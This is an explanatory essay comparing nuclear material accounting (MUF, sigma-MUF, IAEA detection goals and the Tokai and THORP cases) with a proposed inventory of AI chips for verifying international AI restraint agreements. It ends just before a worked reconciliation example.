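# Accounting for AI chips: what "material unaccounted for" in nuclear safeguards can and cannot teach

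## Why an AI agreement would need a count of chips

Nuclear safeguards are the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to try to make sure that states do not turn civilian uranium and plutonium into weapons. Much of the work is comparing the stock in a plant's records with the stock inspectors find there. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF. Inspectors nearly always find some, because no instrument measures powders and solutions perfectly, and they have rules for judging when it is too large to be measurement error.

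Some researchers want a similar arrangement for artificial intelligence. States would sign a restraint agreement, which limits the development or use of advanced AI, and inspectors would keep accounts of computer chips. How well the nuclear comparison applies depends a good deal on what these chips are, how many exist and whose hands they pass through.

### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a processor built to train and run large AI models by performing huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. People in the industry also call it an accelerator, or a GPU, after the graphics processors that Nvidia's designs developed from. Nvidia, an American company, is the largest seller. Its H100, part of the Hopper generation, came out in 2022, and the Blackwell generation followed. Google has its own line, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. An H100 cost about $34,000 at release, according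 to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI. A single chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, roughly as much as a microwave oven.

Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its output. Researchers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The largest training run that Epoch AI had on record in mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 chip can in theory perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a compact format now common in AI. At that rate, one chip would take nearly 8,000 years to complete the Grok 4 run. A hundred thousand chips would take about a month, and in practice a good deal longer, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other.

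Developers have increased training compute partly by using more chips. This accounted for some 40% of the growth, while better chips accounted for about 27% and longer runs for about 33%, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited in *How AI Chips Are Made* by IAPS, an AI policy think tank. So a frontier project leaves a large physical trace, because it needs a building full of expensive chips and enough power to run them.

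### From designer to data centre

The AI chip supply chain starts with a few companies and ends with a great many. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei design most AI chips. All of them except Huawei send their designs to one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all of the world's supply, mostly in Taiwan. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the fast memory that AI chips need and ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the processor in a finished package. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. US export controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, and it now relies on a separate manufacturing chain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Ascend chips made up roughly 6% of units in 2025.

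A finished chip must be installed in a server, commonly with seven others, or in a rack that holds 72, before it can be used. Nvidia sells some complete servers itself, which made up a fifth of its data-centre revenue according to one 2023 estimate that Epoch AI uses in its sales model. Firms such as Dell and Supermicro assemble or sell most of the others. Distributors and resellers then pass many of those servers on to smaller buyers, sometimes across several borders, before they reach a data centre. The data centre's operator may use the chips or rent them by the hour to customers on another continent.

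AI chips become harder to track each time they are sold. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. These companies have strong commercial reasons to know where their machines are, so most of the difficulty lies in counting the chips that others hold.

### How many there are

Chips differ so much in power that a bare count reveals little about what their owners could do, so analysts convert each type into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind most public figures, divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit is based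 on chips' specifications, and real performance can differ. It also measures capacity for some uses poorly. Epoch AI reported in *AI chips* in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Two equal totals of H100e may therefore not be equal in every respect.

The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Measured by computing power, the world total was above 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e) when Epoch AI released its database in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The H100e total can be smaller than the chip count because many of the 20 million are older or deliberately weakened chips, each worth a fraction of an H100. About 72% of the computing power sold since 2022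 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes for itself.

The computing power that sellers of AI chips add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, though Epoch AI notes that the rate in 2023 was nearer sixfold. Google's partner Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If the world's total AI computing power grows at the same 2.5-fold rate, it will be nearly 40 million H100e by the end of 2026. Three fifths of it at any moment would be less than a year old, so a state's first declaration of its chips would be out of date within months.

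These are outsiders' estimates, with 90% confidence intervals that mostly span a factor of two. Even for Nvidia, the best documented company, the estimates differ from the company's own figures. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, disclosed that Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model, which infers shipments from revenue and prices, gives 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells, a shortfall of about 460,000 Blackwells. Epoch AI lists several possible reasons, such as revenue assigned to the wrong generation or prices set slightly too high, but does not resolve the difference. Inspectors with a legal right to see Nvidia's invoices would know its shipments far more exactly, but their difficulties would begin further down the supply chain. Epoch AI's totals also include chips that have since broken or gone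 out of service, so they measure chips sold, which exceeds the number still running.

### The export controls

Part of that trouble comes from American policy. The United States had already restricted sales of chipmaking equipment, and sales to particular companies, before it barred exports of advanced AI chips to China more generally in October 2022. Nvidia responded with weaker versions for Chinese buyers, the A800 and H800, which the US banned a year later. Nvidia then made a still weaker chip, the H20, which began shipping in February 2024. The US stopped those sales too in April 2025, then partly relaxed its rules later that year. By November 2026 the best chip that China could buy under licence was the H200, an H100 with more memory, and AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describing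 "a paucity of orders" for it. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued another rule, described in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. It also requires licences for chips going to any data centre that will give companies from China and other listed countries remote use of more than about 750 H100s' worth of computing. The same rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era scheme of January 2025 that was never enforced.

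While Nvidia could still legally sell the H800, China accounted for about 19% of its data-centre sales. Chinese demand continued after the law changed, and smugglers have met some of it, supplying 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025 on Epoch AI's median estimate. Data centres in Southeast Asia have also rented computing power to Chinese customers since the 2022 controls. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects such remote access to supply perhaps a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. A count of chips by location would not detect this use, because a rented chip stays at its recorded location while a customer the seller may not know about uses it.

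### Why the proposals start from chips

A government checking another country's AI research would have little to inspect except chips. Algorithms and trained models are files that a researcher can copy and carry out of the building. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty based on this difference between chips and files. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit which holds that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the treaty, which would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised and frontier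 work takes thousands of them. The coalition would find existing chips, track new ones from the factories and then monitor what the chips do. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (H100e) together outside monitored sites.

The limit on chips makes the limit on training harder to breach. Anyone who kept to the chip limit of sixteen H100s would need about a year at full rated speed to perform 10²⁴ operations and reach the training limit. That protection fails if a state has a few thousand chips that the inspectors have never seen.

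Two other proposals from 2025 also deal with verification. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack and colleagues, examines several possible agreements and how states could verify each. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, sets out six largely independent layers of checks. Some rely on security features in the chips or devices attached to them, and others, such as whistleblower programmes, rely on people. The hardware layers cannot help with a chip that nobody has found, which is presumably one reason for including the human ones.

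A serious objection, which Scher and colleagues discuss at some length, is that better algorithms and data let developers get more capability out of the same computation every year, so the number of chips that matters keeps falling. DeepSeek-R1, a capable Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train by the figure they use, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's total. A thousand H100s running at their rated speed could do that in a little over three weeks. Scher and colleagues propose restricting some AI research as well, which is much harder to verify than a stock of hardware, and they concede that new development methods could weaken the agreement. I think the objection weakens the case for a count less than it might seem to, because it means that the count has to be more exact and allow for fewer missing chips over time.

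### What governments have agreed so far

Political interest in limits on AI grew during 2026, but not yet in anything that would involve counting chips. The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to continue the exchange by November and to open a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese texts, which match closely except that Washington writes "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Before the next summit Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation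 and competition*).

That summit took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Trump announced "joint guardrails" but did not say what they would contain or when negotiators would write them, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the military understanding. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new American chip rule, released three days before the meeting.

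Nothing the two governments had announced by early December 2026 obliges either to declare its chips or let the other count them. The White House's accord with American AI companies covers auditors, board committees and controls on model behaviour, judging by the milestones in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The closest thing to a chip register is a national measure in Malaysia, where the trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

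Suppose a restraint agreement nevertheless came into force, states declared their chips, and inspectors then could not find one per cent of a world stock of 15 million H100e. The missing 150,000 H100e would be 50 per cent more than the largest AI data centre on Epoch AI's list held in September 2024. What would that shortfall show? The chips might be running in a secret state programme that breaches the agreement. They might belong to companies that bought them on the gray market years before and do not want to be found. Or the first count might have been poor, and some of the chips were never where the declaration put them.

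## How nuclear inspectors judge material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors face similar questions whenever a plant compares its records with its stock. If plutonium is missing, somebody may have taken it, or a few kilograms of powder may have stuck to the inside of a machine. Inspectors start with a simple sum to tell which happened.

### Drawing up the balance

Every nuclear account covers a defined place, which the IAEA calls a material balance area. The operator must be able to measure everything that enters or leaves the area and, when necessary, everything inside it. Most plants form a single area. A large reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium, may need several, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008). Operators report material that crosses the boundary but not material that moves within it.

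The operator records additions, such as deliveries, and removals, such as shipments, measured waste and losses through radioactive decay. Usually once a year, the operator also takes a physical inventory: staff clear out the process equipment as far as they can and measure all the material on hand. The time between two physical inventories is the material balance period. At the end of it the operator calculates

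MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

The sum in brackets is the book inventory, the amount that should be there. Suppose a plant begins the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,990 kg. Its book inventory is then 510 kg. If staff find 495 kg, MUF is 15 kg. If they find 520 kg, MUF is −10 kg, an apparent gain. Measurement error can produce an apparent gain as easily as an apparent loss.

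These are the operator's own figures, and an operator who was helping the state to divert plutonium could falsify them. Inspectors therefore examine the records, choose a random sample of containers and measure the contents themselves. The IAEA (2022) gives the formula for the size of that sample in its *Safeguards Glossary*:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of containers, β is the accepted chance of missing a diversion, and D is the smallest number of containers a diverter would have to empty. If 200 containers each hold 2 kg of plutonium, a diverter who wants 8 kg must empty at least four. Inspectors must measure 88 containers for a 90% chance of picking at least one of those four, but only 11 for a 20% chance. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary gave 90% and 20% as the "high" and "low" detection probabilities.

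A diverter might also leave the records alone, let the stolen plutonium show up in MUF, and hope that inspectors blame poor measurement. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF. A more careful diverter would overstate the amount of plutonium in the waste, which would bring MUF back down to a level that raises no suspicion unless inspectors check the waste.

### Why the difference is rarely zero

Inspectors at a reactor can count the fuel assemblies, which stay whole, so material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero and any other figure calls for an investigation. Plants that handle uranium and plutonium as powders, solutions or gas have no such items to count. Their staff have to work out how much plutonium a tank holds, and according to a statistical manual for inspectors (IAEA, 1982), the error in the result comes from several steps. Staff measure the weight or volume of the contents, then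 draw a small sample, which may be slightly richer or poorer in plutonium than the rest. A laboratory then analyses the sample, which adds further error.

Some of the plutonium is also hard to measure accurately. Powder clings to equipment and collects in cracks and corners, and operators call this trapped material holdup. Scrap contains moisture and impurities that make the instruments less accurate. In reprocessing, a little plutonium stays behind in the chopped-up metal tubes that held the fuel. These hard-to-measure amounts can accumulate from one year to the next.

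Measurement errors can be random or systematic. Random errors make some measurements too high and others too low, so they partly cancel out over a year. Systematic errors, such as those from a slightly miscalibrated scale, stay the same from one measurement to the next, so taking more measurements does not reduce them.

Suppose a reprocessing plant receives 8,000 kg of plutonium a year in 400 batches of 20 kg, and measures each batch with a random error of 0.7%, or 0.14 kg. Over the year these errors add up to only about 2.8 kg, because they mostly cancel. Now suppose the calibration may also be off by about 0.7% in an unknown direction. This error affects every batch in the same way, so it reaches 56 kg by the end of the year. The plant measures its output with other instruments of the same quality, which adds another 56 kg of uncertainty.

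The input and output errors may point in opposite directions, so together they come to about 79 kg rather than the 112 kg their sum would give. The method in *MUF and SigmaMUF*, part of the documentation for accounting software from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, is to add the squares of independent errors and take the square root of the total. The opening and closing stocks add much less error because they are small beside a year's throughput and, when the same instrument measures both, much of its systematic error cancels in the subtraction.

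Sigma-MUF is the standard deviation that material unaccounted for (MUF) would have if nobody had taken anything. The IAEA expects it to be about 1% of throughput at a plutonium reprocessing plant, or 80 kg for a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year. It expects 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant, 0.5% at a plant that makes plutonium fuel, 4% in a scrap store and 25% in a waste store. The IAEA derived these values from operating experience in the 1970s and still listed them in 2022.

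### The detection goals

The IAEA compares shortfalls with the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material for which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The figure allows for material lost in manufacturing. One significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% uranium-235).

Inspectors also need to discover a diversion quickly, because finding it after the bomb exists is of little use. The IAEA estimated how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal bomb parts, pessimistically assuming the state had already built and tested everything else. In 2001 the agency defined detection time as the longest delay it could allow between a diversion and its discovery, and it set goals that roughly followed those estimates.

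| Material | Significant quantity | Estimated time to make bomb parts | Detection goal, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg plutonium | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxides and other compounds | 1 month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from oxides and other compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg plutonium | 1–3 months | 3 months |
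| Uranium enriched below 20% | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The numbers come from the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of outside experts that proposed them to the IAEA in 1977. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) reports that the panel recommended a 90% to 95% chance of detecting a diversion of one significant quantity and a false-alarm rate below 5%. A false alarm is a test result that indicates missing material when nobody has diverted any.

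Some critics consider the goals too lax. Cochran, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argues in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005) for cutting the significant quantities of plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight. His group estimates that a technically advanced state could make a small bomb from 1 kg of plutonium. He also finds it puzzling that the IAEA allows a month to detect the loss of metal that a state could turn into bomb parts in seven to ten days. He thinks that estimate is realistic because, by his reckoning, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He adds that even a month leaves diplomats no time to stop the state.

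The IAEA has since made the goals more flexible. It now defines detection time as an estimate of the time available to discover a step on a state's possible route to a bomb, and it plans inspections state by state. Even in 2001 it accepted longer detection times in states where it had concluded that there were no undeclared nuclear materials or activities, because a state without a secret plant for processing stolen plutonium would need longer to use it. That reasoning depends on the IAEA's ability to find secret plants, which Kuperman and colleagues doubt.

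### Where to set the alarm

The plant described earlier handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and has a sigma-MUF of 80 kg. If nobody takes anything, its annual MUF will vary around zero and fall between −80 and +80 kg in about two years out of three. Inspectors have to choose a threshold above which they will treat a shortfall as suspicious.

If inspectors accept a false alarm in one of every twenty years when nothing is removed, they must set the threshold at about 1.65 sigma, or 132 kg. If somebody then removes 132 kg, measurement error will push the reported MUF below the threshold about half the time, and the inspectors will miss the loss. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss must exceed the threshold by another 1.65 sigma, for a total of 3.3 sigma, or 264 kg, which is 33 significant quantities.

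The chance of an alarm falls quickly as losses get smaller. The figures below assume that errors follow a normal distribution. They also show the chances if inspectors choose a false-alarm rate of 1%, the IAEA's example value in 2022, which raises the threshold to 186 kg.

| Plutonium removed in the year | Chance of an alarm, threshold 132 kg | Chance of an alarm, threshold 186 kg |
|---|---|---|
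| None | 5% | 1% |
| 8 kg (1 significant quantity) | 6% | 1% |
| 80 kg (10) | 26% | 9% |
| 132 kg (16.5) | 50% | 25% |
| 264 kg (33) | 95% | 83% |

Diverting enough plutonium for one bomb, about 8 kg, would barely change the odds of an alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold to 40 kg would not help much. Inspectors would get a false alarm in about three out of ten years without a diversion, and they would still miss an 8 kg diversion about two times in three.

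The IAEA has to investigate false alarms, and the operator may have to interrupt production. Kuperman and colleagues add that operators who get too many false alarms may start to ignore alarms or even switch off the detection system. A high false-alarm rate could therefore lead to more missed diversions.

### The dispute over large plants

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in 1990, in a paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group that campaigned against the spread of nuclear weapons. His example was Japan's planned plant at Rokkasho, which would reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists returned to the argument in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005). He reports that Miller put the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect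 at 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. Miller used the same 3.29-sigma formula with a 1% uncertainty, so his figure implies a throughput of about 7,500 kg.

Miller thought it was reasonable to treat the detection goals as the standard that effective safeguards must meet, and by that standard the IAEA would fail at Rokkasho. Lyman found little improvement by 2005. The IAEA's expected uncertainty for a reprocessing plant was still 1%, and no report he had seen on the Rokkasho safeguards claimed they could meet the goals. The IAEA had once used a less demanding target, the accountancy verification goal, based on what measurements at a given plant could detect. It had dropped this target from its inspection criteria by 1991. Lyman allows that some people saw the change as a tightening of standards, but suggests it also hid the limits of what material accounting could detect.

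The IAEA does not dispute the arithmetic. Shirley Johnson, who had led its Rokkasho safeguards project, wrote in 2009 that a 1% uncertainty on about 8,000 kg came to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Kuperman and colleagues quote her conclusion that the IAEA therefore "requires added assurance by additional measures", many of which inspectors could carry out during random visits at short notice. She had earlier acknowledged that even an uncertainty of 0.7% or 0.8% would leave the system far short of the goal. At 0.7%, the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect would be about 185 kg.

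The defence of the system is that the goals were never meant to test each plant. The advisers who proposed them in 1977 called them provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms, as Cochran recounts. According to the IAEA handbook, MUF is only an estimate of how much material might have been available to divert, and is not in itself a sign of diversion. Accounting is the IAEA's main tool, with containment and surveillance as important additions. In practice, inspectors seal tanks and stores so that nobody can open them unnoticed, and they place cameras where spent fuel moves. If a seal on a tank is intact, the inspectors have good reason to believe that the plutonium is still inside, even if they are uncertain of its exact weight.

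This is a reasonable defence of the inspections, but it means that inspectors cannot confirm from the accounts alone that a bomb's worth of plutonium is still there. It is hard to say how much the other measures add. Inspectors can calculate from known errors what a balance will detect, but a camera's value depends on whether a diverter would have to pass in front of it. Kuperman and colleagues point out that many parts of a reprocessing plant are a tangle of pipes, valves and pumps that seals and cameras cannot cover. They also wrote in 2014 that the extra measures Johnson had called for were not yet in place.

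Lyman proposed that inspectors accept more false alarms, as travellers accepted strict airport screening after the attacks of September 2001. Based on the figures above, this would probably achieve little at a plant the size of Rokkasho, but it makes more sense at a small one. A pilot plant that separated 800 kg of plutonium a year would have a sigma-MUF of about 8 kg. Inspectors there could detect the loss of one significant quantity half the time if they accepted a false alarm about once every six years.

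Inspectors could also close the balance more often. At Rokkasho's scale, about 154 kg of plutonium would pass through in a week, and 1% of that is 1.5 kg. Leaving aside errors in measuring the stock, inspectors who closed the balance every week could reliably detect a sudden loss of about 5 kg, well below one significant quantity. Miller made a similar calculation. But a physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so nobody could take one every week. Operators instead estimate the stock while the plant is running, a method called near-real-time accountancy. These estimates are rough. One system used for them at Rokkasho had a total measurement uncertainty of 6%, according to Kuperman and colleagues.

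Frequent balances also do little to detect slow diversion. Someone who took 154 g a week would have 8 kg at the end of the year, and each weekly balance would show a loss of only a tenth of sigma. Inspectors could add up the weekly results, but the statisticians Rudolf Avenhaus and John Jaech, cited by Sandia National Laboratories, showed that this can do no better than a single balance over the whole year. Dividing the plant into smaller areas has the same limitation. More balances do help inspectors detect sudden thefts and work out when and where a loss happened.

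### Plutonium in the gloveboxes at Tokai

Japan's Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai started up in 1988. It made mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides, inside gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets where technicians handle the powder through built-in gloves. Staff soon noticed that an unusual amount of plutonium was sticking to the equipment. The operator, PNC, worked with the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States on a system that measured this stuck material, called holdup, without opening the gloveboxes.

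By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg, nearly nine significant quantities. PNC argued, plausibly, that the plutonium was stuck in the gloveboxes, and its instrument readings supported this. But according to Lyman, the instrument had an overall uncertainty of about 15%, which on 69 kg is more than 10 kg. So even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not rule out with 95% confidence that somebody had taken enough for a bomb. It wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open, remove the plutonium and analyse it in a laboratory.

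PNC refused, and the dispute was not public until the Nuclear Control Institute revealed it in 1994. PNC then agreed to shut the plant down. It spent $100 million on cleaning out the old gloveboxes and installing new ones, and in November 1996 it announced that MUF was below 10 kg. The explanation had been broadly right, but confirming it took more than two years after the dispute became public, in a country that the IAEA had never accused of intending to divert plutonium. The remaining MUF may still have exceeded one significant quantity.

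A similar problem came to light in France in 2009, when workers were dismantling a fuel plant at Cadarache that had closed in 2004. Areva, the plant's former operator, had estimated that about 8 kg of plutonium remained in the gloveboxes. Kuperman and colleagues report that workers had collected 22 kg two weeks into the clean-up, and that the French Atomic Energy Commission expected the total might reach 39 kg, which is 31 kg more than Areva's estimate. An operator that can overlook that much plutonium inside its own equipment would have trouble noticing if some of it went missing.

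The Tokai site also had a reprocessing plant, which had run since 1977. Its problem was the shipper-receiver difference, the gap between the amount the sender records and the amount the recipient measures. Nobody can weigh the plutonium inside a spent fuel assembly, so the shipping figure for a reprocessing plant is an estimate. In January 2003 Japan disclosed that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium over its lifetime than it should have received, a gap of almost 3%. A few months later Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal tubes from the fuel, and 29 kg to radioactive decay into americium, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts that anyone could know these amounts so precisely, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in waste.

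### The leak at THORP

THORP was a large reprocessing plant at Sellafield, in north-west England, run by British Nuclear Fuels Limited (BNFL). Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, inspected the plant under its own safeguards, with the same goal of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a month. In 2001 BNFL and Euratom officials told an IAEA symposium that near-real-time accountancy was fully operational there.

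In 2004 a pipe feeding one of the plant's two accountancy vessels began to leak. Staff measure the dissolved fuel in these tanks as it enters the process, and the accounts begin with that measurement. Over the following months 83.4 cubic metres of solution escaped, containing an estimated 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium, nearly 24 significant quantities. Several safety indicators that should have revealed the leak were not working. The company's safeguards department, which kept the accounts, was the first to notice a sign of trouble, an abnormal shipper-receiver difference in March 2005. By then the leak had lasted eight months, and confirming it took another month.

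The accounts revealed the loss, which the safety instruments had missed, but seven months late by the standard Euratom had set itself. BNFL's own review gave credit to the safeguards department but explained that the accounting system was designed to provide overall balances, not to track material in near real time. Lyman found this hard to reconcile with the 2001 claim, which he called a bluff. Euratom had access to the operator's accounts and apparently to process data as well, and ran its own statistical tests, yet he found no indication that its inspectors had noticed the leak any sooner.

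## Chips are counted, not measured: a balance for AI chips

The trouble at Tokai and THORP came from powders and solutions, which staff can measure but not count. AI chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so an inspector can count them, and a careful count has no measurement error. The nearest nuclear equivalent is therefore a store of sealed fuel assemblies, which inspectors hold to stricter rules than they do a reprocessing plant.

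### Items and bulk material

The IAEA's 2022 glossary divides nuclear material into item form and bulk form. Items are units that inspectors can identify one by one, such as fuel assemblies or drums. Bulk material is loose liquid, gas or powder, or large numbers of small solid units, such as fuel pellets, that the accounts do not identify individually. Pellets are as easy to count as chips, so the classification depends partly on record-keeping. If a restraint agreement recorded only totals, such as 40,000 H100s at a site, its chips would be more like pellets than fuel assemblies, because an inspector could not tell whether a chip in a rack was a declared one or a substitute.

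MUF should be zero in any area that holds only items, such as a reactor, and the IAEA tests it statistically only in areas that handle bulk material. The tolerances given earlier, such as 1% of throughput at a reprocessing plant, reflect how well people can weigh and analyse plutonium, and they have no equivalent for chips. Applying them to chips would be a serious error, because inspectors would treat a shortfall like the hypothetical 150,000 H100e as normal.

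Chip accounts will still contain mistakes. The IAEA's definition of measurement error excludes mistakes such as a wrongly copied number, and its 1982 statistical manual assumes that inspectors have already taken steps to keep them out of the data. In a chip account, these are the only innocent errors. Nobody can calculate their size from the accuracy of a scale, so chips have no sigma-MUF and inspectors have no formula for setting the alarm threshold. But unlike a particular gram of plutonium, each missing chip has a serial number and a last recorded owner and location that inspectors can follow up.

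The IAEA's accounting handbook compares nuclear accountancy with financial accounting and inventory control, but warns that it differs greatly from financial accounting. Accounting for chips would be much closer to inventory control, though the number of chips makes a perfect result unlikely. A large power reactor has roughly two hundred fuel assemblies in its core, and the IAEA treats a site as an item facility only if the items stay intact on site. A big AI data centre has tens of thousands of chips, and its technicians open the servers to replace parts. Inspectors there should still aim for no discrepancies, but they should expect to spend time explaining small ones.

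### The balance for a state

A state's chip account would follow the same pattern as a plant's account of plutonium:

Chip shortfall = opening stock + production + imports − exports − certified destruction − chips found

The first five terms give the book stock, the number of chips that should be in the country. The last term is the number that inspectors have verified there. Someone independent needs to watch the chips being shredded and certify their destruction, because a state could otherwise report chips as scrapped and keep them.

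*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways to check compliance, three of which would supply figures for this balance. Inspectors at chip factories could establish how many chips were made, customs records would show imports and exports, and visits to data centres would give the number found. Wasil and colleagues add that a state could get round customs checks by making its own chips or using older ones. The balance still has an advantage over the one for a plutonium plant, where the operator supplies all the figures that inspectors check. Most states buy their chips abroad, so a government that wanted to hide some would have to deal with the exporter's records as well as its own. The opening stock is the weakest figure, because it depends on the state's first declaration.

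Suppose a state starts the year with 200,000 chips, makes none, imports 120,000, exports 15,000 and destroys 5,000. Its book stock is 300,000. Inspectors find 295,500, a shortfall of 4,500, or 1.5%.

That figure is a net one. When inspectors compare serial numbers, they might find that 6,000 entries in the register match no chip they found, and that 1,500 chips in the racks are not in the register. Plutonium accounts cannot separate losses from gains in this way, so an unexplained gain in one tank may cancel a loss from another. Chip inspectors can work through both lists, and they should take the surplus as seriously as the shortfall, since an unlisted chip may be the result of a typing error or may have been smuggled in. A balance of zero would not show that every chip is accounted for, because 1,000 missing chips and 1,000 unlisted ones also add up to zero.

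### How honest records fail to balance

Many of the missing chips may be in transit. If the world's AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, it grows by about 1.8% a week. If a chip takes four weeks to get from the factory to a working rack (an assumption, and perhaps a low one), about 7% of the stock is in transit or in boxes. For a stock of 15 million H100e, that is about a million. A shortfall of 1% equals only four days' growth. An exporting country that dates shipments by departure and an importing country that dates them by arrival could easily disagree by that much even if no chips were missing.

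The IAEA handles the same problem by transit matching, pairing each recorded shipment with a recorded receipt. It sends states a statement of the results twice a year and asks about any unmatched records. This would be too slow for chips, because at the same rate of growth the stock would increase by more than half between statements.

Staff may have entered boxed chips in the register by copying the supplier's packing list. The IAEA's reporting codes distinguish figures that an operator measured on the spot from figures carried over from another site. A chip register would need a similar mark to show which numbers someone had read from the chips themselves. Once inspectors had opened a box and read the numbers, they could seal it and check only the seal on later visits.

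Broken chips can cause discrepancies in the account, depending on how the operator records them. An operator may send a failed chip to its maker and get back another with a different serial number. If the operator records both movements, the account balances. If it records only the replacement, the book stock is one too high and a chip seems to be missing. If it records neither, the totals agree but the serial numbers don't match. Chips that staff throw away without a certificate also stay on the books. In nuclear accounts, the IAEA has separate codes for measured discards, accidental losses and stored waste, so each kind of removal has its own entry.

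Repairs can also move chips without changing the total. In many servers, each chip sits on a module that a technician can remove and fit into another machine. If the register lists chips by server, one such move leaves the first server a chip short and the second with one too many. The IAEA allows for something similar through rebatching, in which an operator reports a decrease in one batch and a matching increase in another at the same time. A simpler solution for chips is to make the module the unit of account and record the server as its current location. The agreement would also have to define a chip. Each of Nvidia's main Blackwell chips contains two pieces of processor silicon in one package, so a factory counting pieces would report twice as many chips as a data centre counting packages.

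Double counting can create a false shortfall or hide a real one. A company may own chips that are housed in another firm's building, and if both firms declare them, the book stock will be too high. Comparing serial numbers reveals this quickly. A more worrying error is for an inspector to count the same chips twice because a truck moved them to the next site overnight, which would hide a real shortfall. In nuclear plants, the IAEA uses seals and cameras partly to make sure that inspectors verify each item only once. Chip inspectors could seal racks for the few days of a count or visit several sites at the same time.

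For the state with a shortfall of 4,500, the reconciliation might look like this. The figures are invented.

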